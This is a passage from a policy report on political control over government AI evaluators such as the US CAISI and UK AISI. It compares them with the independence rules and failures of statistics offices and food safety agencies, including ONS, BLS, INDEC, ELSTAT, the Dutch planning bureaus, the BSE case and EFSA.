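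In his letter of 26 June, the Republican senator Ted Budd accepted the security concerns and welcomed the NSA's involvement. He asked Cairncross and Kratsios to let the centre publish its research "to the extent possible", because open findings help other researchers and companies. His main example was the DeepSeek work, which he said helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products. Budd addressed the letter to those two White House officials and only copied in Lutnick, whose department employs the centre's staff. That fits the later report that the two men were already helping to run the centre.

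Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, wrote to Lutnick on 13 August to ask why the centre had removed documents about its testing agreements, had been unable to publish assessments, and had stopped releasing findings on Chinese censorship (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). He asked for answers by 1 September. The letter is less reliable on the changes of leadership, since it says in one place that Fall resigned and in another that Fall was ousted.

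Both politicians argued for openness mainly by citing Chinese models, which is politically safe in Washington. But the administration could satisfy most of what they wrote by publishing more reports like the one on GLM-5.3. Budd's general argument, that published tests help everyone who builds or studies AI, applies equally to American models, though he did not press the point. Khanna's question about blocked assessments also covers American models.

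The centre's mission statement gives staff a reason to publish bad news about foreign models first, and so do most of the focus areas that NIST (2026) listed in March 2026. These included encouraging the adoption of American AI abroad and tracking competition with China, but also supporting the secure use of American AI.

### Closer to the White House

On 12 October The Information reported that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials, whom it did not name, to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. By then the centre had become CAISSI, following Trump's order of 29 September. The order replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). In October Trump made Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, responsible for coordinating AI policy.

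On 8 November the Associated Press described a looser arrangement. Two former officials, who asked for anonymity to protect current staff, said that people at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The two accounts may describe the same change at different stages. Both rely on anonymous sources, and the White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about the centre.

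An unnamed White House official told The Information that the move was made because poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where decisions were made. The Mythos affair supports this explanation. The centre had some of the government's best technical staff, including Paul Christiano, who formerly led alignment research at OpenAI, yet it had only a marginal role in the most important AI decision of the year. A director who works near the president's advisers might at least get them to read the centre's results.

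Closeness might also bring the centre money, which it needs. The Associated Press put the centre's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's. Transformer's figure for 2026 was about $15 million, because it included half of a two-year $10 million government loan, and it put UK AISI's budget at almost six times that. By either comparison, UK AISI gets roughly $80 million to $90 million. OpenAI has also asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

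Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. The informal reporting line makes such interference harder to check, because a White House adviser could ask a tester to hold back a report without leaving a document for Congress to request.

An evaluator can work close to the head of government and still publish, as the British one has. UK AISI moved to the Cabinet Office in the same year, and afterwards published results on named OpenAI models and its directors' warning to the prime minister. The American centre had stopped publishing about American models long before anyone planned to move its officials. Where the staff work therefore probably matters less than what the White House wants from them, though moving them closer makes it easier for the White House to get what it wants.

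Congress could better protect the centre from changing attitudes. No dedicated law sets out its duties, and companies do not have to follow its advice. The AI Security and Innovation Act, a bill before the House in July, would have written the centre's existing work into law and raised its funding to $20 million. It also called for a study of whether to move the centre out of NIST. Some members of Congress had discussed moving it to the Department of Energy, War or State, partly because Commerce's mission of economic growth could conflict with safety. A separate draft, the Great American AI Act, would have authorised $100 million, but its sponsors had not introduced it.

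### A testing framework nobody can read

The administration has also kept secret its rules for testing new models. Officials completed a voluntary framework for testing advanced models in August 2026. Tucker (2026) reported that month in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* that the process could influence how companies develop AI, even though many of its details were confidential. On 10 September, CBS News reported that the White House had still not released the framework.

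Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, had requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act and then sued. By 15 September the government had already handed over 132 pages of records, but Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found nearly everything of substance blacked out. He could learn little more than that Kratsios and the government's chief technology officer, Ethan Klein, had taken part in the discussions. Deana El-Mallawany, the group's lead lawyer, told him that secret rules known only to a few powerful people were "fertile ground for corruption".

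Later in September the two sides reached an agreement in the case. But in early November the Office of the National Cyber Director wrote to the group, declining to produce key documents about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The records the lawsuit had produced by then were heavily redacted.

Officials may have good reason to keep parts of the framework secret, such as the exact score that triggers closer review, but probably not any rules on who may approve a public report. A lawsuit can force them to defend each redaction before a judge, but that takes time, and companies were already submitting models under the framework. Even if Protect Democracy won completely, it would get only the rules and would have to request the test results separately.

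## Case histories from statistics offices and official forecasters

Rules on who may see, change or delay an AI evaluator's report are often secret or missing. Britain and the United States have long published such rules for official statistics. Statisticians face a similar problem to AI evaluators, because they work for the government and regularly have to publish figures that embarrass it, such as a fall in employment. Some also work in a department with a promotional mandate. The US Commerce Department, for example, houses both CAISI and the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which estimates economic growth.

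Statisticians have some advantages that AI evaluators lack. Most statistics come out in a regular series, so a gap is obvious, as when a 43-day government shutdown prevented the United States from publishing an unemployment rate for October 2025 (Mutikani, 2026, *Veteran economist, insider Matsumoto wins Senate approval as BLS commissioner*). AI evaluations rarely form such a series. A national price index also reveals no company's trade secrets, and it draws on so many shops that no single one can block it, whereas a developer can block an evaluation of an unreleased model. A safeguard that works for statistics may therefore need strengthening for AI evaluation, and one that fails for statistics is unlikely to be enough.

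### Britain's law and the end of early access

Until 2007 Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) answered to the finance minister. The *Statistics and Registration Service Act 2007* gave its work to a new Statistics Board, now known as the UK Statistics Authority. HM Treasury's notes on the Act (2007) describe the Board as a non-ministerial department, which operates at arm's length from ministers. Most of its members are non-executives, the monarch appoints its chair and the national statistician, and it reports to Parliament. Ministers keep some influence because one of them must approve the number of staff and their terms of employment.

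The Act also covers statisticians inside ordinary departments, who produce a large share of British statistics. The Board writes a Code of Practice, checks figures against it and publishes the results. Figures that comply get an official quality label, which the Board can take away. If the Board thinks a minister's figures need checking and the minister refuses to submit them, the minister must tell Parliament why. But nobody can sue a department for breaking the Code, so the main penalties are bad publicity and the loss of the label.

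The Act defines official statistics to include any statistics that a government department produces. It is unclear whether UK AISI's test scores would count, and the institute doesn't present its reports as official statistics.

Parliament barred the Code from covering pre-release access, and a Cabinet Office minister sets those rules instead of the Board. A 2008 order let ministers and officials see most statistics up to 24 hours before the public. A parliamentary committee later asked the government to let the Authority set these rules, according to Civil Service World's *PASC calls for legislation to control pre-release access to statistics*. Ministers still set them, according to the UK Statistics Authority's *Pre-release access*.

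The order allowed early access but did not require it, so the head of the ONS could refuse. In March 2017 John Pullinger, then national statistician, cut the number of people who saw ONS figures early and how long they had them. By June he had decided that these limits weren't working. Pullinger (2017) wrote in *Letter from John Pullinger to Sir David Norgrove 15 June 2017* that the likely damage to public trust outweighed any benefit, and he ended early access from 1 July. Norgrove (2017), the Authority's chair, agreed in *Letter from Sir David Norgrove to John Pullinger 15 June 2017* that ministers should not see statistics before Parliament and the public.

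Outside pressure helped end ministers' early access to official statistics. The Conversation's *In a victory against spin, ministers lose pre-release access to statistics*, by the director of the Royal Statistical Society, describes a letter to The Times with 114 signatures, one for each person who had early access to that day's employment figures. Research Professional News' *ONS to stop giving ministers preferential access to official data* (2017) reported that there had also been suspicious market movements before some releases.

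Pullinger allowed for exceptions but promised to make them public. The ONS list had 45 entries by March 2026. Five date from July 2017 to the end of 2019, and 25 from 2023 to 2025. Some only amend earlier arrangements, and most involve the Bank of England or the Office for Budget Responsibility, the official forecaster, which need the figures for their own work. Others cover crime and migration, both politically sensitive subjects in Britain. The ban may be weakening, but outsiders can count the exceptions and ask about each one.

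Ministers can still see their own departments' statistics early. DSIT updated its policy on this access in May 2026, while it still hosted UK AISI. The department keeps a release calendar for the next 12 months and confirms each date at least four weeks ahead. If a confirmed date changes, it must explain why. Ministers, advisers and press officers may normally see a release at most 24 hours before publication, and the department publishes their job titles alongside it. They may not use their access to change the content, presentation or timing. The chief statistician can withdraw access from anyone who breaks the conditions.

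UK AISI's founding documents contain no rules on who can see its reports. DSIT therefore had strict controls on who could see a routine statistical table, but no published controls on who could see a report that a company's AI model could help attackers.

An AI evaluator that copied the statistics policy would be left with two gaps. The policy applies to figures in their final form, but the main danger for an AI report is that someone softens an earlier draft. The policy also exempts the production team, including those who oversee it. That exemption would probably have covered Jade Leung when she was both UK AISI's chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser. To close these gaps, an evaluator would need to log who comments on drafts and bar anyone with a political role from its production team.

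### The American rules

American rules on releasing economic figures grew out of a political dispute. In 1971 the Nixon administration drew wide criticism for how it described new unemployment figures. Congress responded with monthly hearings on the unemployment rate, and the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the president's budget office, issued Statistical Policy Directive 3, according to OMB (2008).

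OMB's *Statistical Policy Directive 3* covers the most important economic indicators, and the government publishes their release dates in advance each year. The 1985 version also requires agencies to announce changes to their methods far enough in advance for users to object. This makes it harder to adopt a convenient new method just before a bad result.

The president may see the figures early, through the chair of the Council of Economic Advisers. Officials must wait after the release before commenting in public, so that the statisticians' account comes out first. OMB's *Update of Statistical Policy Directive No. 3* (2024) cut this wait from an hour to 30 minutes. Within the Commerce Department, BEA's *Security and Release Procedures* (2025) limits early access to people with a clear need to know.

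Directive 1 requires statistical agencies to produce relevant and timely information, make it accurate, stay objective, and protect the confidentiality of the people who supply the data. Congress wrote the directive into law in the Evidence Act of 2018 (AERA, *OMB Issues Final Trust Regulation Rule*, 2024). A rule that took effect on 10 December 2024 explains how agencies should carry out these duties, and directs the rest of the government, including the agencies' host departments, to "enable, support, and facilitate" their work (OMB, 2024).

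The 2024 rule covers 16 agencies and units, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Fundamental Responsibilities of Recognized Statistical Agencies and Units, the Trust Regulation* (2025). The Commerce Department's AI testing centre is not one of them. The commerce secretary therefore has to follow written rules for growth figures but no equivalent public rules for AI evaluations.

The table compares the arrangements for early access.

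| Findings | Who sees them early | How early | What the public can find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| ONS statistics | Nobody, unless the national statistician makes an exception | Varies | ONS lists each exception |
| DSIT's official statistics | Ministers, officials, advisers and press officers | Normally up to 24 hours | Job titles, with each release |
| US jobs report | The president and White House economic officials | From the previous afternoon | The general rules |
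| UK AISI and CAISSI reports | No public rule | No public rule | No regular record |

### Argentina takes over its price index

In early 2007 Argentina's government took control of the consumer price index at INDEC, the national statistics office, and replaced the official in charge of it. Cavallo (2021) reports in *Real Time Inflation Measurement* that the government had earlier tried to find out which shops INDEC sampled. Statistics offices keep such lists secret because a government could press those shops to hold their prices down, making the index look better without making most people's shopping any cheaper. An AI developer that learned an evaluator's test questions could do something similar.

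The economist Alberto Cavallo checked Argentina's official price index against public supermarket prices. From October 2007 to March 2011, he collected prices from the website of the largest supermarket in each of Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Venezuela. Supermarkets don't sell everything a price index covers, so a gap in one country could have come from the method. But online prices closely followed official inflation in the other four countries (Cavallo (2013), *Online and official price indexes*). In Argentina, official inflation averaged 8.5% a year between 2007 and 2011, while the online index averaged 20.1%. Over four years, prices would rise by about 39% at the official rate and more than double at the online rate.

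According to Inflacion Verdadera (2017), Cavallo's project also published a food and drink index that applied INDEC's pre-2007 methods to prices from two large supermarkets in Buenos Aires. His choice of formula is therefore unlikely to explain the difference.

Argentina's government had both a political and a financial reason to report low inflation, because it owed money on bonds whose value rose with the official price index. In 2011 it fined private economists who published higher estimates. The International Monetary Fund censured the country over its data in 2013, and a new government began rebuilding the index in 2016.

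In Argentina, the statistics staff lost control over their own work. INDEC still published a figure every month, so checking its release calendar would not have revealed the problem. Outsiders need their own data to detect a false figure. Independent testers can collect such data on AI models on public sale, but they can't check a government's account of an unreleased model or a classified test the way Cavallo checked milk prices.

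### Greece prosecutes its chief statistician

Greece had misreported its public finances for years when its debt crisis began in late 2009. In 2010 it set up a new statistics office, ELSTAT, whose independence a law guaranteed. Andreas Georgiou, an economist from the International Monetary Fund, took charge. That November the office put the 2009 deficit at 15.4% of national income, up from an estimate of 13.6% in April. Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, accepted the new figure and continued to defend it.

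Many Greeks blamed the larger deficit for harsher spending cuts, and Georgiou's opponents accused him of inflating it. Prosecutors charged him in 2013. Over the next six years, Greek courts repeatedly dropped and revived the main charges. In 2017 an appeals court convicted him of breach of duty for sending the figures to Eurostat without a vote of ELSTAT's board, a charge that did not depend on whether the figures were wrong. It gave him a two-year suspended sentence.

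Georgiou's critics argued that the board existed to supervise decisions like this one. But the European code of practice for statistics makes the head of a statistics office solely responsible for the content and timing of its releases. If a board had to approve a deficit figure, its members could block it for political reasons. In 2023 the European Court of Human Rights found that Greece had denied Georgiou a fair trial, because its highest court had not explained why it refused to refer his question about EU law to the EU's own court.

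In the Greek case, the figure survived, although the statistician lost his protection. Eurostat probably helped preserve it, because it was checking Greece's accounts and Greek ministers could not give it orders. A joint report with a foreign AI evaluator might offer some of the same protection, but only if the foreign partner also had a copy of the results and the right to publish them on its own.

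The prosecution may still have weakened later statistics in ways nobody can measure. Georgiou's successors know that he spent years in court over an accurate figure that Eurostat had accepted. Legal independence can let a director publish today but leave them exposed to a hostile government five years later. An evaluator's staff would need legal protection for findings they published in good faith, including after they left.

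### Canada stops asking

In 2010 Stephen Harper's government in Canada decided to replace the compulsory long census form, which asked a sample of households about subjects such as work and housing, with a voluntary survey. Supporters objected to threatening people with punishment for not answering personal questions. Statisticians replied that poorer people and some minorities would be less likely to answer, and that a bigger sample would not correct the resulting bias.

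Tony Clement, the minister in charge, led an industry department that also had a promotional mandate. His public remarks suggested that Statistics Canada was comfortable with the move to a voluntary survey. Munir Sheikh, the agency's head, could not publish the confidential advice he had given, and resigned on 21 July. He wrote in his resignation statement that a voluntary survey could not replace a compulsory census.

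The government went ahead with the voluntary survey anyway. About 69% of households responded in 2011, down from about 94% for the compulsory form in 2006, and Statistics Canada withheld results for more than 1,000 small communities because the data were too poor. A new government restored the compulsory form for the 2016 census.

Sheikh let the public know by resigning that the minister had misrepresented the advice, but the data still went uncollected. The office's freedom to publish was also of little use, because it could not publish data it did not have. Ministers could limit an AI evaluator in the same way by telling it not to examine a particular company or type of risk.

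In 2017 Canada changed its Statistics Act to deal with this kind of dispute. Only the cabinet can now give the chief statistician orders about methods, and it must lay them before Parliament. The minister can still decide which statistics to collect, but the chief statistician can require the minister to put such an instruction in writing and make it public before acting on it. The law also gives the chief statistician a fixed term and allows dismissal only for good reason.

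This reform is modest because an elected minister still has the final say on what is worth measuring, but the minister can no longer give the order quietly and attribute it to the experts. The same rule would suit an AI evaluator, since ministers have legitimate reasons to set its priorities. It would not expose a minister who gets the same result by cutting the budget.

A government can also pressure a statistics office through control of the office's computers. Sheikh's successor, Wayne Smith, resigned in 2016 because he thought the government's shared computing service had too much power over Statistics Canada's work. An AI evaluator that rents its computing power through a host department could have the same problem.

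### The American dismissal of August 2025

On 1 August 2025 President Trump dismissed Erika McEntarfer, who ran the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS). Earlier that day the bureau had reported weak job growth and cut its estimates for the previous two months. Trump called the numbers "rigged", according to the Economic Policy Institute's *Firing BLS Commissioner Erika McEntarfer*, but offered no evidence. Neither her four-year term nor the 2024 rule on statistical agencies, which had been in force for less than eight months, protected her.

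Trump first chose E.J. Antoni, a conservative economist who had criticised the bureau, to replace her, but withdrew the nomination after some Republicans opposed it. William Wiatrowski, the bureau's long-serving deputy, ran it until the Senate confirmed Brett Matsumoto by 51 votes to 47 on 7 August 2026. Matsumoto had worked at the bureau since 2015 and was on leave at the White House when Trump picked him. Erica Groshen, a former commissioner, said Matsumoto was like the bureau's earlier commissioners and worried her much less than Antoni had.

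Mutikani found no evidence that anyone had manipulated the data. After McEntarfer's dismissal, the bureau reported job losses in several months and later a jump in inflation. Hours before the vote on Matsumoto, it announced the largest downward revisions since those that had led to the dismissal. This is good evidence that the bureau was independent in practice, because its staff published bad news when they had an obvious reason to fear the consequences.

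Several things may have protected the figures. Hundreds of people work on them, the methods are public, and investors would notice a number that didn't fit the rest of the economy. Matsumoto told senators that he would be the only political appointee at the bureau, and that career staff would approve any change of method and announce it beforehand. AI evaluators have far fewer staff and no comparable series to check a result against, so removing one director could affect their findings much more.

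The protection that career staff provide is also weakening. The administration plans to move about 50,000 federal employees into a category called Schedule Policy/Career, which unions say would make them easier to dismiss. The category is meant for people who work on policy, but Groshen fears that officials will apply it to statisticians too. More than a third of the bureau's senior posts were vacant at the start of 2026. Heckman (2026), in *Staffing cuts are leaving federal statistical agencies stretched thin*, reported that experts expect replacing the lost expertise to take time.

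In 2025, a shortage of resources led the US Bureau of Labor Statistics to collect fewer consumer prices and stop publishing about 350 detailed producer price indexes. Nothing suggests that the cuts were meant to hide bad news, and the bureau had been short of money under both parties. But a government that did want less information published could achieve this by underfunding the bureau, without altering any report.

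The rules on early access failed in a more ordinary way. On the evening of Thursday 8 January 2026, Trump posted a chart containing figures from the jobs report due about 12 hours later. It showed that private companies had added 654,000 jobs "since January" (Bloomberg, *Trump Posted Unpublished Jobs Data Early on Social Media*, 2026). White House economic officials get an advance copy on Thursday afternoon and sign confidentiality agreements, but the chart came from the summary they write for the president (Newsday).

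The White House said it was reviewing its procedures, according to Fortune (2026). The directive bars officials from releasing the figures early, but OMB, which issued it, works for the president, and the bureau could hardly stop briefing him. A ban on early access is easier to enforce when the evaluator withholds the finding until publication, as the ONS now does with most of its figures.

### Dutch forecasters inside ministries

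The Netherlands has kept its official forecasters inside government departments. CPB, the economic policy bureau, is part of the economics ministry and forecasts growth and public spending. Two other planning bureaus cover the environment (PBL) and social and cultural questions (SCP). If control of an office's budget and staff always led to suppression, these bureaus would rarely publish anything that embarrassed ministers.

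The Dutch planning bureaus' main protection is a directive the prime minister issued in 2012, Staatscourant's *Aanwijzingen voor de Planbureaus* (2012). Ministers may not instruct a bureau on its research methods or the content of its reports. The bureaus must publish their results, in principle as soon as the work is finished. When Parliament asks for a study, the minister must pass on the request immediately and unchanged. At least 80% of the bureaus' work must be funded from the state budget. The explanatory notes describe this funding as roughly constant and separate from particular assignments.

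The government can influence what the bureaus study, but not the findings they publish. Ministers control each bureau's finances and personnel and can, within reason, name subjects that its yearly programme must include. The director adopts the programme after hearing the cabinet's views, and PBL's *Hoofdlijnen werkprogramma 2026* (2026) confirms that this discussion took place. According to the notes to the directive, the bureaus may also face budget cuts.

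The bureaus do publish bad news. PBL's *Climate and Energy Outlook of the Netherlands 2025* (2025) put the chance of meeting the country's 2030 emissions target at less than 5%. The finding concerned the results of government policy, unlike the UK AISI directors' warning of November 2026. PBL also reports on the subject regularly, so the government couldn't have dropped the report without people noticing.

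In 2012 members of the Dutch liberal party D66 told the government that the subject was important enough to need a law rather than a directive, according to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house. A later cabinet could rewrite a directive without asking Parliament. CPB's director made a similar point in *Uitvoeringstoets taken volgen uit herziene Europese begrotingsraamwerk* (2025), a letter about a bill to implement new EU budget rules. He wrote that the ban on instructions was not in any law and that the minister formally decided whether CPB could accept invitations to speak to Parliament, although in practice CPB had never met any obstacle to accepting them.

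The Dutch Tweede Kamer's *Implementatiewet herziene Europese begrotingsregels* (2025) bars the economics minister from instructing CPB on its tasks under the budget rules, including appearing before Parliament when invited. The finance minister must also follow CPB's assessments of the budget or publish an explanation within two months. The upper house accepted the bill in October 2025 without debate or a vote (Eerste Kamer's *Hamerstukken* (2025)). The bill doesn't extend the same legal protection to PBL, SCP or the rest of CPB's work.

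CPB's director expected the new law to change nothing in practice, which suggests that custom already protected the bureau. Dutch governments are coalitions, and each party may want a forecaster that its partners can't control. Opposition parties use the bureaus too. A country without these habits might copy the directive and get much less from it.

Some evidence suggests that the rules matter as well. The directive covers the planning bureaus but not ordinary departmental research centres, such as the justice ministry's WODC, which worked in the same political culture. In 2017 the Dutch television programme Nieuwsuur reported that justice officials had pressed WODC to change its research on drug policy. One case can't separate the effect of the rules from that of a bureau's fame, since ministers would find it harder to interfere with CPB than with a centre few voters have heard of.

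The Dutch rules also let a political party ask a bureau to assess its plans in confidence and keep a bad result secret. The party loses that confidentiality if it uses any of the analysis in public debate. The bureaus may not accept requests from commercial organisations. An AI evaluator couldn't adopt that ban, because it has to work with companies, but it could adopt the confidentiality rule. A developer that quoted a favourable result in its publicity would then have to let the evaluator publish the rest.

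## Case histories from food safety agencies

When a food safety agency reports a problem with a particular product, people may stop buying it, and the companies that lose sales are often ones the government wants to support. The Dutch planning bureaus mostly avoid this difficulty. In Britain, one ministry was responsible for both supporting an industry and protecting its customers. After this arrangement went wrong in the 1990s, European governments tried several ways of separating the two jobs.

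### BSE and the ministry of agriculture

In November 1986 British government vets identified a new brain disease in cattle, bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), which newspapers later called mad cow disease. It spread because cattle were eating feed made partly from the remains of other cattle. The vets worked for the Ministry of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food (MAFF), which supported the farming industry and was responsible for food safety.

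A public inquiry led by Lord Phillips, a senior judge, examined the government's handling of BSE and reported in October 2000. It found that the State Veterinary Service had kept information about the disease from the public in the first half of 1987, and concluded that this should not have happened. One of the ministry's pathologists had warned in December 1986 that BSE could damage exports and might have implications for people, and he marked his note confidential for those reasons. The secrecy slowed the science, because vets outside the ministry couldn't report cases of a disease they had never heard of.

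The government then took sensible precautions while telling people there was almost nothing to worry about. It banned the contaminated feed in July 1988. In February 1989 a group of scientists led by Sir Richard Southwood reported that the risk to people was remote, but that the consequences would be extremely serious if this was wrong. That November the government banned the use in human food of brain, spinal cord and other parts of cattle likely to carry the infection. Officials repeated the reassuring part of the Southwood report for years, often without the warning. In May 1990, after a cat had died of a similar disease, the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his four-year-old daughter a beefburger in front of the cameras.

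On 20 March 1996 the health secretary, Stephen Dorrell, told Parliament that ten people had a new form of Creutzfeldt–Jakob disease, a fatal brain illness, and that the most likely explanation was exposure to BSE. The European Union banned exports of British beef a week later. By the time Phillips and his colleagues signed their report, more than 80 people had died or were thought to be dying.

The inquiry rejected the account, which many people still remember, of a cover-up to protect farmers. "The Government did not lie to the public about BSE," it concluded, because ministers and officials believed what they said about the risk. It also found that MAFF had no policy of favouring producers at the expense of consumers, and that most of those responsible for the response deserved credit. It criticised delays, poor enforcement and a campaign of reassurance meant to prevent panic. The reassurance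 also weakened the precautions, since slaughterhouse workers who thought beef was safe had less reason to remove every piece of spinal cord.

The BSE case is therefore poor evidence that a department with a promotional mandate will order its scientists to suppress adverse findings. The early secrecy gives some support to the theory of conflicting goals, because staff were worried about exports. But the fear of panic was not limited to the farming ministry. The chief medical officer, who worked for the health department, also told the public in 1990 that beef was safe to eat. Moving an AI evaluator out of a ministry that tries to attract investors would not prevent that kind of mistake.

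The Southwood report is the closest parallel to an AI evaluation. An evaluator might report that a model probably can't help someone make a weapon, but that the tests were short and an error would be very serious. If ministers quote only the first half for the next five years, the public will be badly informed even though nobody suppressed the finding or lied.

### What the Food Standards Agency may publish

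Parliament passed the Food Standards Act in November 1999, before the inquiry had finished, and the Food Standards Agency (FSA) opened the following April. The FSA's main objective is to protect public health in relation to food. It advises ministers, informs the public and monitors how well local authorities enforce food law.

The agency is a government department without a minister. The *Food Standards Act 1999 Explanatory Notes*, which MAFF helped to write, describe a board with a chair, a deputy and 8 to 12 other members. The health secretary appoints most of the ordinary members, the governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland appoint the rest, and the agriculture minister appoints none. The board chooses every chief executive after the first, but health ministers must approve its choice. The agency lays its annual report before Parliament.

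The Food Standards Agency's power to publish is much stronger than anything in the founding documents of UK AISI. Under *Food Standards Act 1999, Section 19*, the agency may publish its advice to ministers and any other information it holds "in such manner as it thinks fit". It must obey data protection law, other statutory bans and the courts, but no other prohibition applies. It must also consider whether confidentiality outweighs the public interest in publishing, so a company's commercial secrets count in the decision but don't give the company a veto. The agency doesn't have to weigh confidentiality on behalf of an enforcement authority whose performance it criticises, so a local council can't use commercial secrecy to hide its failures.

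According to the official commentary on section 19 in *Food Standards Act 1999*, the power to publish was expected to give the agency influence as well as independence. Ministers could reject its advice, but they would normally have to explain why. However, the Act only permits publication, so the agency can withhold a finding without breaking section 19.

The agency's board partly makes up for this by meeting in public. Just Food reported that, after the BSE inquiry published its findings, the agency promised to discuss the lessons at an open meeting and pledged that vital information on food risks would "never again" be withheld from the public.

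### The subjects taken away in 2010

By 2010 the Food Standards Agency had spent years arguing with food manufacturers about "traffic light" labels, which use red, amber and green to show how much fat, sugar and salt a product contains. On 12 July, Ramesh (2010) reported in *Food Standards Agency to be abolished* that the new health secretary, Andrew Lansley, planned to close the agency, and that critics accused the government of giving in to big business.

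The government kept the agency but reduced its role. In *Machinery of Government changes*, Cameron (2010) announced on 20 July that the agency would remain responsible for food safety as a department without a minister. In England, nutrition policy would go to the health secretary. The environment secretary would take over the labelling and ingredient rules that didn't concern safety. The environment department was MAFF's successor and also supported the food industry, so some of the work went back to the kind of department Parliament had taken it from ten years earlier.

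The Scottish Government's *Future arrangements to secure food standards and safety in Scotland* lists the responsibilities the health department received on 1 October 2010, including front-of-pack nutrition labels, calorie information in restaurants, portion sizes, nutrition surveys and research, and efforts to cut salt, fat and sugar.

The motive is uncertain. The new coalition was closing and merging many public bodies, and a health department has good reasons to run nutrition policy. But the government took away the subject on which the agency had most annoyed manufacturers, and it could do so without amending section 19. The agency kept its right to publish what it knew, but it would no longer run the nutrition surveys in England that might have produced awkward findings. A government could do the same to an AI evaluator by leaving it free to publish on cyber-attacks and having another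 unit test chatbots for children.

### Naming the supermarkets

In 2014 the agency itself held back a finding it had promised to publish. It had started testing shop-bought chickens for campylobacter, the most common cause of food poisoning in Britain, and planned to take about 4,000 samples over 12 months. It would publish the results after every 1,000 or so, naming the retailers and processors. On 23 July the board decided to leave the names out of the first set, as reported in Food Manufacture's *FSA defends campylobacter ‘name and shame’ U-turn* (2014).

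The agency's policy director, Steve Wearne, told the board that industry and "other government departments" were concerned that people would misread incomplete data. It is unclear which departments objected. The consumer group Which? argued that the public had a right to the figures. According to FoodNavigator's *FSA reverses Campylobacter name and shame plan* (2014), the eight board members were divided, and the chairman, Tim Bennett, halted the naming.

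The statistical objection was reasonable for some shops but not for others. Over the full year, the Food Standards Agency tested 4,011 samples. It found campylobacter on the skin of 72.8% of the chickens, and 19.4% were heavily contaminated. The table shows the heavily contaminated share for two retailers and for the group of smaller chains and convenience stores. The last column gives a rough estimate of the range the agency would have had to report after one quarter, if it had found the same share in a quarter as many samples.

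| Retailer | Samples in the year | Heavily contaminated | 95% range, full year | Approximate 95% range, one quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesco | 1,235 | 12.8% | 10.9–14.6% | 9–17% |
| Waitrose | 111 | 18.4% | 10.8–26.7% | 4–33% |
| Smaller chains and convenience stores | 589 | 23.9% | 20.5–27.4% | 17–31% |

One quarter's results could have shown almost nothing about Waitrose, but they might well have shown that Tesco's chickens were cleaner than those from the smaller shops. The agency could have published every retailer's name with its range and warned readers not to rank retailers with small samples, but it chose to withhold all the names.

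The first results, in August, put contamination at around 60% but named no retailers. Shortly before the next set came out in November, Torjesen reported in *Supermarkets with the most Campylobacter infected chickens will be named and shamed* that it would name them. The names therefore appeared four or five months later than planned, but well before the end of the full year of sampling that Wearne had said was necessary.

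The agency had a strong legal right to publish but chose to delay after hearing from the industry and other departments, and no minister had to order the delay. This case fits the self-censorship theory better than BSE does. But the agency had announced a timetable and its board decided in public, so Which? could object before the vote and journalists could report the change of plan the next day. If the agency had not announced a timetable and had decided in private, outsiders might never have known that it had considered publishing the names.

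### Europe separates the scientists from the decisions

The FSA both advises on risks and helps run the system that controls them. The European Union divided these jobs more sharply after its own food scares. Risk assessment means working out how dangerous something is and how certain the evidence is. Risk management means deciding what to do about it, considering costs, alternatives and public opinion as well. A 2002 law gave risk assessment to a new body, the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), and left risk management to the European Commission, the member states and the European Parliament.

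EFSA uses panels of outside scientists and can start an assessment without a request. The 2002 law requires it to publish its scientific opinions as soon as the panels adopt them, including the views of any scientists who disagree. The Commission therefore can't delay an opinion until a more convenient time. If EFSA and another official body reach different conclusions, they must try to settle the dispute or publish a joint explanation of it.

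For years EFSA was less open about the evidence behind its opinions. Companies that want to sell a pesticide or additive supply most of the safety studies, and EFSA treated many of these as commercially confidential. The system was criticized during a dispute about the widely used weedkiller glyphosate, when more than a million Europeans signed a petition for a ban and greater openness about safety studies. In March 2019 the EU's General Court ruled that EFSA had been wrong to refuse access to parts of the glyphosate studies.

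The EU adopted a transparency reform that June, which took effect in March 2021. EFSA now publishes companies' studies early in the process, so other scientists can check them before the agency reaches a conclusion. A company can keep information secret only if it falls within a fixed list of categories and the company shows that disclosure would do significant harm. Even then, EFSA can release it if urgent action is needed to protect health.

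The reform also makes it harder to hide a study with unfavorable results. A company must tell EFSA about each study it commissions for an application, and the laboratory must report it too. If the company later leaves the study out without a good reason, its application is invalid. The rule deals with the problem Dye described, because EFSA knows which studies exist. A government could apply the same rule to its own AI evaluator by having it register every test with an outside body.

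The same reform brought governments closer to EFSA in one respect by giving every member state a seat on its management board. The board deals with budgets and work programmes. It doesn't approve scientific opinions, but its members could still influence which subjects get funding.

EFSA's 2023 opinion on bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics and food can linings, was very unwelcome to manufacturers. It cut the estimated safe daily intake from 4 micrograms per kilogram of body weight to 0.2 nanograms, a 20,000-fold reduction that put most consumers over the limit. The European Medicines Agency and Germany's food risk assessors disagreed with the method, and EFSA published documents setting out the disagreements. In December 2024 the European Commission banned the chemical from most materials that touch food.

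The case is good evidence that EFSA can publish bad news about an industry, and that policymakers sometimes act on it. It is weaker evidence that EFSA can publish findings that embarrass the Commission itself, though the new limit did imply that the official limit had been far too high for years.

### German assessors inside the agriculture ministry

Germany found BSE in its own cattle in November 2000, after politicians had assured people that German beef was safe. The health and agriculture ministers resigned within two months. In 2002 Germany split risk assessment from risk management, but left both under the ministry responsible for farming. The Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR) assesses the risks, and a separate federal office helps manage them. The law that created BfR frees its scientific assessments and research from ministers' instructions and gives it the task of informing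 the public about health risks.

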